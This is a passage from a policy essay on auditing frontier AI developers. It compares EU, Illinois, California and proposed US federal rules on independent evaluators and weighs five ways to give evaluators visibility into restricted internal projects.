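Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6 and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

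The Act doesn't put European inspectors in developers' offices. In the example of the edited logs, the Commission would probably hear nothing in March, because it would have no reason to ask. The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to regular scrutiny. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but the developers arrange the testing themselves.

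### American state law and Anthropic's draft bill

Illinois has gone furthest among the states whose rules Charnock and colleagues describe. Its SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit them. The word "retain" suggests that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that requires it. That section also requires developers to publish a safety framework, so an auditor might have no reason to look at a project that the framework doesn't cover.

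Under California's SB 53, developers report to the government directly rather than through an outside evaluator. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This requirement doesn't depend on a public release, so it could cover a restricted project. But the developer conducts the assessment and writes the summary.

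A federal law might replace both. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its models. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department.

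That deadline would improve on the current arrangements, because a serious finding would reach someone outside the company quickly. But it would apply only once an evaluator had found something, and press accounts of the draft mention no right to enter restricted projects.

The draft is also lax about who can be an evaluator. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." This is plausible if developers must buy an audit and can choose among sellers, because competition would then reward leniency. The draft would also override the Illinois and California laws, though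 Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws.

The main alternative in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It also requires outside evaluations, but with standards and licensing for the evaluators. Licensing would exclude the worst evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most agreeable licensed one.

Anthropic has a reason to fear broader government powers. In June the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, and Anthropic's draft would require the government to get a court's approval to block a model. But this concern is about who can stop a release, and an evaluator could have a legal right to see every project without the government gaining any new power to block releases.

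### Five changes and what they would cost

Developers could fix some of these problems without waiting for a law. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and narrow rights to redact. Restricted projects would need more, starting with a way for evaluators to learn that the projects exist.

A developer could keep a register of its restricted projects and show it to the evaluator. Each entry might give a codename, a start date, the number of staff, the computing power used and a responsible manager, without describing the method. The evaluator could then compare the total computing power listed with the developer's overall use, and a large gap would suggest an unlisted training run. But the register would be worth stealing, because it would show a competitor where the developer was putting its people and computers. It would also miss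 small experiments and projects that managers had recorded as part of something larger.

The developer could also notify the evaluator of everything it is excluded from, including things it hadn't asked to see. The law on covert action requires similar notice when the President informs only the Gang of Eight. The main difficulty is the number of exclusions, since a large company keeps most people out of most things. The two sides would have to agree on which exclusions require notice, perhaps those from any large training run and any system that monitors models. The developer would also have to tolerate reports that mention a project the evaluator was kept out of, which might alarm readers even if the project was harmless.

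If the developer gave a reason for each refusal, the evaluator could suggest a way around the problem, such as reading a document in a locked room. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer provide any further information evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share. They acknowledge that disputes over requests could delay a review. "Trade secret" could also become a stock answer, as "sources and methods" sometimes does for intelligence agencies, but a written reason is harder to change later.

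An evaluator who thinks a reason is bad needs somewhere to appeal. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious or unresolved concerns to bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to the government. Directors can overrule managers, but they may have little time and may sympathize with the company. An outside arbitrator would be more independent, but would need vetting and technical knowledge, and would be one more person who knew the secret. An appeal that began in January might not finish before the April report, so the evaluator should be free to publish that it was pending.

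A guaranteed minimum term, with removal only for a stated cause such as a leak, would stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access after criticism, but it might leave the developer stuck with a slow or incompetent evaluator. A maximum term would limit how friendly the two sides could become. The NRC lets resident inspectors stay at one plant for no more than seven years and requires them to disclose existing relationships with the plant's staff.

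When the NRC set maximum terms for inspectors at each plant, an early GAO report found that moving would cost an inspector an average of $7,700 of their own money, and that the NRC had delayed compulsory moves because many inspectors might resign. The GAO preferred other ways of keeping inspectors objective. In AI, the problem would be finding replacements, because few organizations can do this work and a new one would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that many experts own shares in AI companies, so strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the best candidates.

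Notice of exclusions is probably the best of the five to start with. It would cost less than rotating evaluators or setting up an appeals body, and a developer could give it without revealing how a project works. But a developer that agreed to all five by contract could still refuse to renew the contract, and only a law could prevent that.
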